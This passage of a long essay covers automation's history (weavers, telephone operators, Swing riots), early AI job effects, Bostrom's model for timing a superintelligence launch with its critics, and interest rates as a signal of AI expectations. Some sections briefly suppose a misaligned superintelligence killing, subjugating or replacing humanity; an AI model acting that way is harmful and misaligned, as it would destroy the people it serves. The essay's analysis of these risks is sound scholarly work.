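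Other people benefited from the same changes. Building labourers' real wages rose steadily. Crafts cites estimates that the number of lower-middle-class families, such as those of clerks and shopkeepers, grew from 253,000 (8.6 per cent of all families) in 1798 to 649,000 (15.4 per cent) in 1846.

### Health in the new towns

Wages also don't reflect how living near the work affected people's health. In 1842 the reformer Edwin Chadwick reported that the average age at death in labouring families was 17 in Manchester and 38 in rural Rutland. Those figures exaggerate the difference, because fast-growing cities had many small children, who were the most likely to die. Using better methods, the historians Simon Szreter and Graham Mooney still found a large gap. They estimated in 1998 that life expectancy at birth in the big provincial cities fell from about 35 years in the 1820s to 29 in the 1830s,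 when the national figure was around 40. Life expectancy in those cities didn't clearly pass its 1820s level until the 1870s, after cities had begun to spend heavily on sewers and clean water.

Adult height is another measure, since children who are hungry or often ill grow less. In 1990 Roderick Floud, Kenneth Wachter and Annabel Gregory used military records to argue that British men born in the 1830s and 1840s grew up shorter than those born a little earlier. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the army took volunteers, as Howard Bodenhorn, Timothy Guinnane and Thomas Mroz pointed out in 2017. When civilian jobs paid well, taller and healthier men had less reason to enlist, so the average recruit could get shorter even if the population didn't. The mortality figures don't have this problem, because registers of deaths include everyone.

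### The telephone operators

We can't tell how much of the weavers' trouble came from the power loom, because we can't compare Lancashire with an otherwise identical county that didn't have it. American telephone companies came closer to running an experiment.

In 1920 operators connected telephone calls by hand, and the job was among the most common for young American women. Over the next twenty years AT&T, the main telephone company, installed mechanical switches across more than half the network so that callers could dial for themselves. It converted one city at a time, and usually switched everyone in a smaller city at once. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) uses this staggered timing to compare cities that had switched with similar ones that hadn't. Its main sample is 2,846 cities of up to 100,000 people, 261 of which had converted by 1940.

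They studied two groups separately. To follow women who were already operators, they matched individuals across two censuses ten years apart, using family trees from a genealogy website to trace women who had changed their names on marriage. They then compared each operator with working women of the same age, race, marital status and neighbourhood. Operators in converted cities were less likely to be working ten years later, and those who were working were more likely to be in a lower-paid occupation. Older operators were especially likely to have stopped working. Many women of that period left paid work anyway as they aged, which limited the total loss, but switchboard work was one of the few jobs that could become a career for a woman.

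To see how young women who came later fared, Feigenbaum and Gross compared each city before and after its conversion. The number of women aged 16 to 25 working as operators fell immediately by 50 to 80 per cent. Since many women held the job only briefly, this may have closed off a first job for 10 to 15 per cent of the age groups that had relied on it most. Yet the share of young women in work did not fall. More of them became typists and secretaries, at similar pay, or worked in restaurants for less. The limited wage data show no sign that young women's pay fell overall.

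Most of the new secretarial jobs were in industries that had not employed secretaries before. Feigenbaum and Gross take this as evidence that employers found new uses for workers who had become easier to hire. In an earlier version of the paper (2020), they noted that the jobs were new only to those businesses. But in manufacturing cities, and in places where the Great Depression had cut demand, the losses seem to have outweighed the new jobs.

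This is the best evidence that a local economy can absorb the sudden loss of an occupation within about a decade. But the shock was small, affecting around 2 per cent of young women's jobs. The same women could also take typing and restaurant jobs, which were not being automated at the time.

### Threshing machines and Captain Swing

English farm labourers had fewer alternatives. Threshing, which separates grain from straw, was their main winter job until machines driven by horses or water spread during the Napoleonic Wars. A machine could finish in weeks what had kept labourers busy for months, according to a policy brief quoted in Conversable Economist's *The Captain Swing Riots* (2019). Between the summers of 1830 and 1832, about 3,000 riots broke out across the countryside. Rioters burned farmhouses, sent landlords threatening letters signed by an imaginary "Captain Swing" and, above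 all, broke threshing machines.

Attacks on machines don't prove that machines caused the unrest, since hungry people might attack whatever is nearby. For *Rage against the Machines* (2020), Caprettini and Voth collected new data on where farmers used threshing machines and found more riots in those places. But farmers in poor or badly run parishes might have been quicker to buy machines, and those parishes might have rioted anyway. To separate the effect of machines from the effect of local conditions, they used differences in soil. Heavy soil suits wheat, the crop that most rewarded machine threshing, and farmers can't choose their soil in response to unrest. Parishes with more heavy soil had more machines, and estimates based on this difference still show that machines were an important cause of the riots.

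The method works only if soil affected riots through machines alone. Wheat districts may also have had longer spells of winter unemployment, which would make the machines look more important than they were. Two further findings support the paper's conclusion: new machines provoked less rioting where labourers could find other work, and more where landowners had enclosed common land and left labourers poorer.

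The riots may have delayed the technology. The 2017 working-paper version of *Rage Against the Machines* reports that farmers in riot areas adopted new technology more slowly for decades, and that fewer people there took out patents. The abstract of the published article drops this claim, so it deserves less weight than the paper's other findings. Courts punished the labourers who took part, having nineteen people hanged and nearly 500 sent to Australia.

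### How long did politics take?

A weaver who was 20 in 1805, when pay was at its peak, would have been these ages when Parliament acted:

| Year | What Parliament did | His age |
|---|---|---|
| 1812 | Made breaking stocking frames punishable by death | 27 |
| 1824 | Repealed the ban on trade unions | 39 |
| 1832 | Gave the vote to more middle-class men | 47 |
| 1833 | Banned children under nine from most textile mills and created factory inspectors | 48 |
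| 1847 | Limited women and teenagers in textile mills to ten hours a day | 62 |
| 1867 | Gave the vote to many working men in towns | 82 |

British weavers asked Parliament for a minimum wage in 1808 and again in the 1830s, and Parliament refused both times. Unions had little legal protection for their funds until 1871. Most farm labourers could not vote until 1884, and women could not vote on the same terms as men until 1928.

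Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) criticise the economist David Ricardo for considering how machines affect productivity, and through it wages and jobs, but ignoring who held power in the factories. Power clearly affected hours, safety and whether six-year-olds worked. It is less likely to explain why the pause in wage growth ended, because real wages were already rising in the 1840s, before most workers could vote and while unions were still weak. That timing fits Allen's account, in which capital catches up, better than an account in which workers win a larger share through politics.

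Workers who could not vote could still frighten voters. The economists Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck found in 2015 that places near the Swing riots were more likely to elect supporters of parliamentary reform in 1831. The first Reform Act passed in 1832. If Aidt and Franck are right, the riots helped extend the vote, but mostly to people richer than the rioters.

### Do great transformations bring mass violence?

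The historian Ian Morris argues that major shifts in wealth and power have always come with enormous violence, and that nuclear weapons make the next one especially dangerous. His examples include the European empires, which conquered much of the world with the help of industrial weapons, and the two world wars, which followed the rise of Germany and Japan as industrial powers.

Almost every century has had terrible wars, so finding one near each transformation proves little. Morris would need to show that violence was worse during transformations than between them, and to set the dates of each transformation before looking at the wars. Events within Britain during industrialisation don't fit the claim well. The Swing rioters destroyed a great deal of property but killed almost nobody, and Britain had no revolution in 1848, when much of Europe did. Morris himself has argued that a person's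 chance of dying violently has fallen greatly over thousands of years. His warning about nuclear war doesn't need the historical law, because a sudden shift in power between countries would be dangerous even if it had never happened before.

### What has AI done to jobs so far?

In August 2025 Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University published *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, the best-known study of AI's effect on jobs. They used the payroll records of millions of American workers and ranked occupations by exposure, meaning how much of the work a language model could do. Since late 2022, employment of early-career workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed ones, after accounting for changes that affected a whole firm. Employment of older people in the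 same occupations held steady or grew. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, and were absent where people mostly use it to help them do the tasks themselves.

The 13 per cent drop in young people's employment in exposed occupations corresponds to the fall in the number of young telephone operators, which was far larger. Feigenbaum and Gross found that young women got other work, but the drop can't show whether young people today are doing the same. Today's pattern may therefore not be the reverse of the telephone case, as it appears to be, in which women already in the job suffered most and later entrants were fine.

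Pay also adjusted differently. Weavers were paid by the piece, so employers could cut their rates every few months, and the jobs lasted for years. Software companies rarely cut salaries and can save money most easily by hiring fewer beginners. Consistent with this, the Stanford team found much clearer changes in employment than in pay.

Remote work is a rival explanation, because most jobs that a language model can do can also be done from home. Natalia Emanuel, Emma Harrington and Amanda Pallais found that software engineers at a large company received more comments on their code when their team sat together, and that junior engineers benefited most. Companies with remote staff may therefore prefer people who already know the work. The Stanford team still found the gap after leaving out occupations that people can do remotely, so remote work probably isn't the whole cause. Rising interest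 rates and overhiring during the pandemic could also have hurt young programmers at about the time ChatGPT appeared. Comparing workers within the same firm accounts for some of these effects, but not for a firm's decision to cut junior programmers in particular.

### What if there are no new tasks?

Displaced workers, or at least their children, eventually found other work in all these cases because there were things that machines couldn't do. Ricardo wrote in a letter in 1821 that if machines could do all the work that people do, there would be "no demand for labor". He had believed that machinery would benefit everyone, but changed his mind that year. Acemoglu and Johnson think he was probably influenced by what he had learned about power looms on a parliamentary committee.

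Allen connects the weavers to a modern version of this idea by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. In their model, automation always reduces employment and labour's share of income at first, and may reduce wages. Cheaper labour then makes it more profitable for firms to invent complex new tasks for people, which in many circumstances restores employment. The secretaries who replaced the telephone operators are an example. But employment recovers this way only if people can do the new tasks better or more cheaply than machines. If AI could learn each new task as soon as a firm invented it, cheaper labour would no longer lead to new jobs.

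The process that ended Engels' pause could also go into reverse. Allen estimates that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour was only about 0.2, meaning that machines and buildings were nearly useless without people to work in them. More capital therefore made workers scarcer and raised their pay. In a simple two-input model, the split of income follows this rule:

profits ÷ wages is proportional to (capital ÷ labour)^((σ − 1)/σ)

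σ is the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. Suppose profits take 40 per cent of income and capital per worker rises by 10 per cent. If σ is 0.2, the profit share falls to about 31 per cent. If σ is 2, because AI systems can easily replace workers, the share rises to about 41 per cent and keeps rising as long as capital grows faster than the workforce. In that case, the kind of saving that helped British workers after 1840 would reduce workers' share of income.

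Wages needn't fall when labour's share of income does, since total income could grow faster than the share shrinks. Wages would be in more danger if AI could do nearly everything for less than it costs a person to live. The economist Wassily Leontief compared workers with horses, which were still needed in the age of steam because railways relied on carts at each end of the line. Tractors and lorries then replaced most of them, and the number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million around 1915 to about 3 million in 1960. Unlike horses, people can vote and own shares, and they often prefer to deal with other people. A weaver's grandson in 1880 could live on a clerk's wage. If AI did the clerk's job too, a displaced worker would have to live on what they owned, what the state paid them, or work that customers wanted a human being to do.

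## Should the transition be hurried or delayed for the sake of people now alive?

A few companies and governments may be able to hurry or delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. Delay would give researchers more time to make it safe. But about 170,000 people die every day, and some of them might have lived if superintelligence had arrived sooner and cured their diseases.

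Whether delay is worth those deaths depends partly on whose interests count. Someone with a person-affecting view judges a choice by its effects on people who already exist or will exist regardless of the choice. Someone with an impersonal view also counts people whose existence depends on the choice, such as the generations who would never be born if humanity died out.

In his 2026 paper on timing, Bostrom applies the first view to people now alive. This surprised many of his readers, since his earlier work had done much to popularise the second. He compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery on a patient who will die without it, and rejects the common comparison to Russian roulette.

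### The break-even point

The paper begins with a choice between launching superintelligence today and never launching it. Without it, people have 40 years left on average. A successful launch raises this to 1,400 by keeping everyone's risk of death at a healthy 20-year-old's, and a failed one kills everyone at once. A launch with a probability x of failure raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

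which is true for any x below about 97 per cent. If success brought only 60 years, the limit would be one third.

The 97 per cent figure is a break-even point for life expectancy, not a recommended level of risk. At a 96 per cent risk, life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 56, but there would be a 96 per cent chance of everybody dying that day. When a reader objected to the figure, Bostrom replied that it would be highly misleading to call such a risk acceptable.

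The limit is also much lower for people who care more about the near future than the distant one. If they discount future years at 3 per cent a year, a year of life 23 years away counts for about half as much as one now. The 1,400 years are then equivalent to 33, and the 40 years to 18, so the break-even risk falls from 97 to 44 per cent.

### How long is it worth waiting?

A more realistic choice is when to launch. In Bostrom's timing model, safety research lowers the risk while people wait. The model uses three quantities:

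- m0 is the yearly death rate before the launch, set at 1/40, or 2.5 per cent.
- m1 is the yearly death rate after a successful launch, set at 1/1,400, or about 0.07 per cent.
- P is the probability that a launch kills everyone, which falls over time.

If the launch happens after t years, people alive today can expect this many more years on average:

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0·t)) ÷ m0 + e^(−m0·t) × (1 − P) ÷ m1

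The first term is the time they live before the launch. The second is the share of them still alive at the launch, multiplied by the chance of success and by 1,400 years.

The best moment to launch is when waiting any longer stops helping. For someone still alive, another year of waiting has two benefits: they live through that year, and the risk falls by −P′, which is worth 14 years of expected life for each percentage point. The cost is an m0 chance of dying during the year and missing a launch worth (1 − P) × 1,400 years. Setting the benefits equal to the cost and multiplying through by m1 gives

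−P′ = m0(1 − P) − m1

Suppose the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth of its current level every year. Its continuous rate of decline, r, is −ln(0.9), or 0.105, so −P′ equals r × P. The condition becomes

P = (m0 − m1) ÷ (m0 + r) = 0.0243 ÷ 0.1304 = 18.6 per cent

A 50 per cent risk takes 9.4 years to fall that far, which matches the figure in the paper's own table. The formula for E(t) also gives the cost of launching too early or too late:

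| Wait before launch | Risk at launch | Share who die while waiting | Expected further years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0% | 700 |
| 5 years | 30% | 12% | 875 |
| 9.4 years | 19% | 21% | 910 |
| 20 years | 6% | 39% | 813 |
| 30 years | 2% | 53% | 668 |

People would lose about a tenth of their expected years of life by waiting 20 years instead of 9.4, but the risk of extinction would fall by two-thirds. Even a modest concern for humanity's survival, beyond one's own, could therefore justify waiting another decade.

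Both very fast and very slow safety progress shorten the best wait. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and halves every year, the best wait is 3.9 years, because the work is soon done. If it falls by only 1 per cent of its level each year, the best choice is to launch at once, with the risk still at 50 per cent, because people would die faster than the danger receded. Long waits make sense when the initial risk is very high and progress is slow but real. With a 95 per cent risk falling by 1 per cent a year, the formula gives 31.4 years. (The paper's table prints 14.3 for this case, apparently by repeating the entry for 80 per cent.)

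### Discounting, better lives and caution

The simple model treats the thousandth year of life as worth as much as the next one, and life after the launch as no better than life now. Bostrom relaxes these assumptions one at a time. For the same 50 per cent risk falling by 10 per cent a year, the results are:

| Assumptions | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | 9.4 years | 19% |
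| Future years discounted at 3% a year | 11.3 years | 15% |
| The same, with life after launch twice as good | 6.7 years | 25% |
| The same, with each extra year worth less than the last | 8.4 years | 21% |

Discounting the future favours delay because most of the benefits of launching would come centuries later and so count for less, while the risk of dying on launch day still counts in full. But if life after the launch is much better, people who discount more heavily also want that improvement sooner. When life becomes twice as good, raising the discount rate from 1.5 to 5 per cent shortens the best wait from 7.7 years to 5.7.

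In this example, even an infinitely good life after the launch would not justify launching immediately. With 3 per cent discounting, the best wait would still be about three and a half years. A better life after the launch makes it more important to reach it, and waiting improves the odds of doing so.

The last row accounts for caution. Few people would accept a coin toss between living twice as long and dying immediately, which suggests that they value extra years less the more they already have. Bostrom uses a typical estimate from health economics, that a life twice as long is worth about 1.7 times as much. Such estimates come from questions about ordinary lifespans, so applying them to 1,400 years is a guess.

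### Whose death rate?

A constant death rate of 2.5 per cent a year gives the right average number of remaining years, but it puts too many deaths too early. About 170,000 people die each day, which amounts to only about 0.75 per cent of the world's population a year. In the model, 21 per cent of people now alive die during the 9.4-year wait, whereas the United Nations' projections imply about 7 per cent. A short delay therefore leads to roughly a third as many deaths as the model suggests.

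The same launch condition also applies with realistic death rates, which start low and rise as today's population ages. The best wait then rises from 9.4 years to about 16, and the risk at launch falls to about 9 per cent. In the example where safety work cuts the risk by only 1 per cent a year, the best choice changes from launching at once to waiting about a decade. These are original calculations that keep the rest of the simple model, including the 1,400 years.

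The best waiting time differs even more between individuals. At world-average mortality, a 70-year-old would do best to wait a little over five years and accept a 28 per cent risk of extinction. A 20-year-old would do best to wait about 28 years, until the risk had fallen below 3 per cent.

The comparison with surgery fails here because heart patients can each choose when to have an operation, while a launch happens on one date for everyone. If that date suits the 70-year-old, the 20-year-old faces about ten times the risk she would have chosen.

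Bostrom accepts that people's interests conflict over the timing of the transition and argues that policy should favor those who are worse off. The old and the sick can't wait for better odds, and the poor and miserable have less to lose. People in poor countries are younger on average, but he thinks they probably still have fewer years left than people in rich ones. Giving all these groups extra weight would make the best date earlier.

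His conclusion depends on what makes someone worse off. An 80-year-old has few years left but has had more life than a child with a fatal illness will ever get. He doesn't think years already lived should count against a person. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 unless they get a drug that would let them live to 50. There is only one dose, and he says the younger one doesn't have a stronger claim to it.

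He also rejects what he calls the "full cup" view, on which dying before about 70 is a misfortune but living far beyond it adds little. That view favors a much later launch, because the old would have little to gain and the young could lose the ordinary lifespan they can now expect. His evidence against it is a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month out of a year of life in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that very old people value staying alive, but it doesn't show that they would risk their grandchildren's lives to do so.

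### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Safety research may not progress at a steady rate. Before AGI exists, researchers have to work on weaker systems and guess which results will carry over to AGI. Once it exists, they can study it directly and perhaps use it to help with the research. Bostrom expects a burst of progress at that point, followed by diminishing returns as researchers use up the easier ideas.

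In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away and the risk starts at 50 per cent. Safety work lowers it by 5 per cent a year until AGI arrives, which brings it to 39 per cent. The risk then falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for three and a half months and 25 per cent a year for the following year, which brings it to 20 per cent. After that, the rate returns to 5 per cent a year. The best pause lasts 1.3 years and ends when the fast progress does.

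If people could also choose when AGI arrives, the best plan in this scenario would be to build it immediately and then pause for the same 1.3 years. The risk at launch would be 26 per cent instead of 20, but the launch would come five years sooner. Bostrom sums up this strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means hurrying towards AGI, then slowing down before putting it to wide use.

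The model assumes the speed of the burst, so it can't provide evidence that the burst will happen. If most of the progress came from slow theoretical work beforehand, hurrying would lose that progress. The strategy also requires a company to hold back when it would have most to gain by going ahead. Bostrom thinks a company could use up its lead over competitors to take extra precautions, but he says that present leads are only a few months. That is too short for a 1.3-year pause unless the competitors stop too.

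In a further version, nobody knows how dangerous the first AGI is, and developers test it each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth. The probability that a system fails a test equals its current risk. The tests can identify a very dangerous system but can't reliably tell a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one. In the five-year scenario, they lower the average risk at launch from 20 to 17 per cent and lengthen the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years. The tests help only if developers are prepared to act on a bad result.

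Ordinary medicine could change the calculation too. If researchers found a way to cut age-related decline by 90 per cent without AGI, fewer people would die during a 50-year wait than during a ten-year delay today. Bostrom discusses this possibility but doesn't estimate how likely it is. Several readers thought the missing estimate was a serious gap, because his argument for urgency assumes that people have no other way to avoid dying of old age.

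### Would the prize be 1,400 years for everyone?

Some readers called the 1,400-year figure arbitrary. In the simple timing model, raising life expectancy after success to a million years would shorten the best wait only from 9.4 years to 9.1, but lowering it to 60 years would lengthen the wait to almost 20. The argument for hurrying therefore depends on superintelligence defeating ageing soon enough to help people already alive. Bostrom acknowledges, when he discusses weaker AI, that clinical trials alone could take years.

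He also assumes that everybody gets the treatment. If only one person in a hundred did, average life expectancy after success would be about 54 years, and the break-even risk would fall to 25 per cent. The other 99 would face a 25 per cent risk of death with nothing to gain.

Another reader pointed out a footnote that allows P to mean the expected share of humanity that dies, as well as the chance that everyone does. On that reading, certain death for 97 per cent of people, in exchange for very long lives for the rest, gets the same score as a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies. Nearly everyone would find the first option monstrous, yet it is arguably better than the second because the survivors could have children. Bostrom replied that his later models leave out less than the first one, that choosing people to kill may differ morally from allowing a technology to go ahead, and that the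 first option would create extreme inequality between the survivors and the dead. These are good reasons to treat the two cases differently, but also to doubt that life expectancy should decide either.

In these models, failure always means that everyone dies immediately. Bostrom says a misaligned superintelligence might spare some people, and he gives this as a reason to tolerate an even higher chance of misalignment. But it might also leave people worse off than dead, or allow a small group to rule everyone else permanently. He doesn't include outcomes like these, which would favour delay.

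### What do people want?

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that the paper measures people's wellbeing but ignores most of their wishes. He expects that ordinary people, if asked what chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept in exchange for a life of 1,000 years, would be baffled rather than answer 95 per cent, or even 1 per cent. He thinks developers should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before launching superintelligence, and he finds it shockingly elitist that the paper doesn't mention consent.

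Bostrom expects the effects of people's concern for their families to roughly cancel out, because grandparents might accept a later launch for the sake of their grandchildren, while the young might want an earlier one to save their parents and grandparents. That seems doubtful, because many people also care about children and grandchildren who haven't been born yet. The people who care are alive now, so even a person-affecting view could count their concern.

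In the discussion on LessWrong, the forum where he posted the paper, Bostrom agreed that people have preferences his calculation leaves out. He said he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but that it was worth working out as one part of a broader moral outlook. He answered the complaint that a surgeon should leave the decision to the patient by saying that a patient can still use an analysis of the risks.

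Häggström had anticipated a defence like this and called the paper's disclaimer "a kind of deniability clause". He holds Bostrom responsible for choosing to publish this half of the analysis first, when policymakers might act on it. The complaint is partly fair. Bostrom writes that he isn't supporting any particular policy, but he states the surgery comparison as fact in the abstract, and few people who repeat the comparison will mention its assumptions. Still, an incomplete argument can be useful, and anyone who favours a long delay should be able to say how many people would die during it.

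One commenter argued that the same reasoning would have led earlier generations to gamble everything on very slim hopes of immortality. That goes too far, because the simple model favours the gamble only if the chance of success is at least 3 per cent. But a generation of alchemists who wrongly put their chances at 5 per cent would have taken the gamble, and estimates of the risk from AI could be just as wrong.

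The commenters also disagreed about how much people care whether humanity survives. Bostrom pointed out that governments spend far more on the present population than on preventing distant harms. Another participant cited work by the psychologist Stefan Schubert and his colleagues, who found that people didn't consider human extinction uniquely bad when asked in the most straightforward way. On the other side, a commenter was sure politicians would call it a catastrophe if everyone alive became infertile but otherwise lived happily, although on the paper's assumptions almost nothing would be lost.

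### Counting future generations

The calculation is very different on an impersonal view. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, sets out the usual case against accelerating before attacking it. Bostrom once estimated that a civilisation spread through space could support far more than 10^23 human lives. Cutting the risk of extinction by one part in a trillion would then be worth 100 billion lives, more than ten times the number of people alive today. On this argument, a few decades of deaths from disease matter very little by comparison.

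Even so, waiting forever isn't the best choice, because a war or an engineered pandemic could destroy humanity in the meantime. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighs this background danger against the one-off danger of launching superintelligence. In this model, the best time to launch is when another year of safety work would raise the chance of a successful launch by the same proportion as that year's background danger would lower the chance of surviving until launch. The rule is almost the same as Bostrom's, but it uses the yearly risk that civilisation ends instead of the yearly risk that a person dies.

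The table applies these rules to the same launch risk, which starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year. The background risk of 0.1 per cent in the last row is only an illustration.

| Whose survival counts | Yearly risk while waiting | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 70-year-old | 2.6%, rising | 5.4 years | 28% |
| The average person in Bostrom's model | 2.5%, constant | 9.4 years | 19% |
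| People now alive, at projected death rates | 0.75%, rising | 16 years | 9% |
| A 20-year-old | under 0.1%, rising | 28 years | 3% |
| Humanity as a whole | 0.1%, constant | 38 years | 1% |

A 20-year-old's best date for the transition is closer to humanity's than to a 70-year-old's, so caring about future generations isn't the only reason to want a long delay. Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. In this example, that would require a background risk of about 0.5 per cent a year.

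Binder also warns that better safety techniques might not always make humanity safer. Suppose a developer who cares only about his own survival would launch once the risk fell to 19 per cent. A technique that cuts the risk from 30 to 19 per cent could persuade him to launch straight away, even though humanity would do better to wait until the risk was 1 per cent.

The forum post's main objection is that the figure of 10^23 lives applies to disasters that would leave nobody to settle the galaxy, such as an asteroid that wiped out all intelligent life. An AI that replaced humanity might settle the galaxy itself. *The standard case for delaying AI appears to rest on non-utilitarian assumptions* draws the same distinction, and infers that people who want delay must care about human survival in particular, not just about total future welfare.

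An AI that wiped out humanity might, unlike an asteroid, leave a civilisation behind. This possibility weakens the claim that extinction by AI would be as bad as extinction by asteroid, but it gives no positive reason to hurry. Even a strict utilitarian would need some reason to think that the AI's civilisation contained welfare, since machines could spread through the galaxy without feeling anything.

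### Growth against extinction

In his 2024 paper *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones studies a trade-off between income and survival. A planner in his model decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant risk of extinction each year.

Suppose, for example, that AI makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year and has a 1 per cent chance of ending humanity each year. Running it for another year is worth the risk as long as people value a year of life at less than ten times their annual consumption. If they now value it at six times, the planner keeps the AI on. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so the multiple rises. When it reaches ten, the planner switches the AI off.

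How soon the planner stops the AI depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption declines. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to people's welfare, the planner runs the AI for 40 years. Consumption rises 55-fold, and the total risk of extinction is 33 per cent. If each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, the planner stops after four and a half years, with a total risk of about 4 per cent.

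Bostrom notes in summarising Jones's work that the planner accepts much more risk if AI also lowers death rates. People who already have plenty of goods may still want more years to enjoy them. An AI that only made people richer would therefore justify far less risk than one that could stop them from ageing, and neither model shows which kind companies are building.

### The 2026 proposals

These questions became practical in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a slowdown that might gain a year or two. Earlier that year, Häggström had criticised Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology* for insisting that pushing ahead with AI's capabilities was the only option. Ord has gone further, making a case for a moratorium.

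For people now alive, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk, P, by more than m0(1 − P) − m1, where m0 and m1 are the annual death rates before and after the transition. At a risk of 10 per cent, the threshold is about 2.2 percentage points with Bostrom's death rate of 2.5 per cent, and about 0.6 points with the actual rate of 0.75 per cent. Suppose a two-year slowdown cut the risk from 10 per cent to 8 per cent, or one point a year. That would justify the delay at the actual death rate but not at Bostrom's. So someone could accept his person-affecting view and a life expectancy of 1,400 years after the transition, and still support Amodei's proposal.

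A slowdown in 2026 might come too early to fit "swift to harbor, slow to berth", in which the useful pause starts once AGI exists. But if today's systems are close enough to AGI that researchers can learn most of what they need from them, the burst of safety progress may already have begun. Amodei's proposal would also let some research continue, which matters if researchers learn more from experiments on newer models than on old ones.

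A 20-year moratorium would be worse for people now alive than a shorter wait. By United Nations projections, about 17 per cent of them would die during it, though most of those people would also die during a shorter wait, or soon after it unless a launch succeeded. From an impersonal view, a lower risk of extinction would easily outweigh those deaths, provided that the moratorium did lower it.

Bostrom lists many ways a halt could go wrong. Development could move to secret projects or less cooperative countries, or an exemption for national security could shift it to the armed forces. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the halt, so that AI would advance dangerously fast once the halt ended. A temporary halt could also become permanent, especially if political hostility to AI had brought it about. A company that pauses by itself avoids most of these dangers because its pause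 ends when a competitor catches up, but that also means it can't pause for long.

Between these extremes, he considers an agreement between the United States and China to suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that the biggest data centres are idle. The pause would last longer than one company's lead, and its fixed end date would make it less likely to become a permanent ban. The two governments would still have to decide in advance what safety researchers should achieve in that time and what would happen if they failed.

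## How do people and institutions plan for a transition they expect to see?

People who expect to be either very rich or dead in fifteen years have little reason to save today. If enough investors expected either outcome, they would lend less, and borrowers would have to offer higher interest. Long-term interest rates are therefore a rough test of whether investors expect AI to transform the world soon. Rates rose during 2026, but not nearly enough to suggest that investors are confident it will.

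### What should happen to interest rates?

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, start from a standard formula that economists call the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + g/σ

Here r is the real interest rate (the rate after inflation), ρ is impatience, g is expected yearly growth in consumption, and σ is people's willingness to shift consumption from one year to another. People with a low σ want steady consumption, so if they expect to be richer later, they are keen to borrow now, which pushes the rate up.

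Suppose impatience (ρ) is 1 per cent and σ is 1. If people expect growth of 1 per cent a year, the real rate is 2 per cent. If they expect 30 per cent, the paper's threshold for transformative AI, it is 31 per cent. That last figure depends heavily on σ. It would be 16 per cent if σ were 2 and 61 per cent if σ were 0.5, but even the lowest of these is far above what investors are used to. The risk of extinction raises ρ, because nobody might be around to spend the money. A 5 per cent chance of extinction each year adds about five points to the real rate.

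Share prices are a worse guide, because the two outcomes push them in opposite directions. Extinction would make shares worthless. Fast growth would raise profits, but it would also raise the interest rate that investors use to value future profits. The winning company might also be privately owned, or a government might seize it.

To test whether expected growth and real interest rates move together, Chow and colleagues used bonds whose payments rise with inflation and professional forecasts of growth and inflation from 89 countries. When forecasters raised their ten-year growth forecast by one percentage point, the real rate typically rose by about half a point. This supports the theory, but changes in expected growth explained at most a tenth of the changes in rates. Chow and colleagues also planned a test based on new patents, which would have been better evidence that growth expectations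 cause rates to change, but it was unfinished in the 2023 draft.

### How much would a mere chance add?

The 31 per cent figure assumes that investors are certain. Most people who expect transformative AI aren't, and uncertainty weakens the signal a great deal. A bond's price is an average over possible futures, and its payment is worth almost nothing to a holder who is dead or immensely rich. If p is the chance of such a future before the bond matures in h years, the most it can add to the yearly real rate is

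−ln(1 − p) ÷ h

The table applies this to two common kinds of bond. The results, like the other estimates below that use the formula, are original calculations.

| Chance of extinction or immense wealth before the bond matures | Most it adds to the 10-year rate | Most it adds to the 30-year rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.2 points | 0.7 points |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |
| 80% | 16.1 points | 5.4 points |

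A 50% chance of an AI transition within thirty years would raise the 30-year interest rate by only a couple of percentage points, and investors could easily attribute that rise to something else.

In the Mercatus Center interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded in March, Halperin put the American 30-year real rate at 2.75 per cent, the highest in 20 or 25 years but still within the normal range. *US-Anleihen* (2026), a German market report, shows that by 23 November the 30-year real rate had reached 3.19 per cent and the 10-year rate 2.78 per cent. The 10-year record is 4.41 per cent, set in January 2000, near the peak of the dot-com boom.

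If rates would be 2 per cent without AI, November's figures are consistent with at most a 30 per cent chance of a transition within thirty years and about 7 per cent within ten. If rates would be 3 per cent, the thirty-year chance falls to about 5 per cent and the ten-year chance to zero. Nobody can observe what rates would be without AI, so these numbers are rough, but they conflict with the AI Futures Project's dates on either assumption. They conflict much less with the views of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts, who give AGI about a 40 per cent chance by 2050, especially as AGI might arrive without causing 30 per cent growth.

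Halperin's claim is similarly limited. He thinks that interest rates are evidence against economic growth of 10 or 30 per cent within the next decade or so, but that it would be hard to tell from them whether investors expected 5 per cent.

### Why have rates risen?

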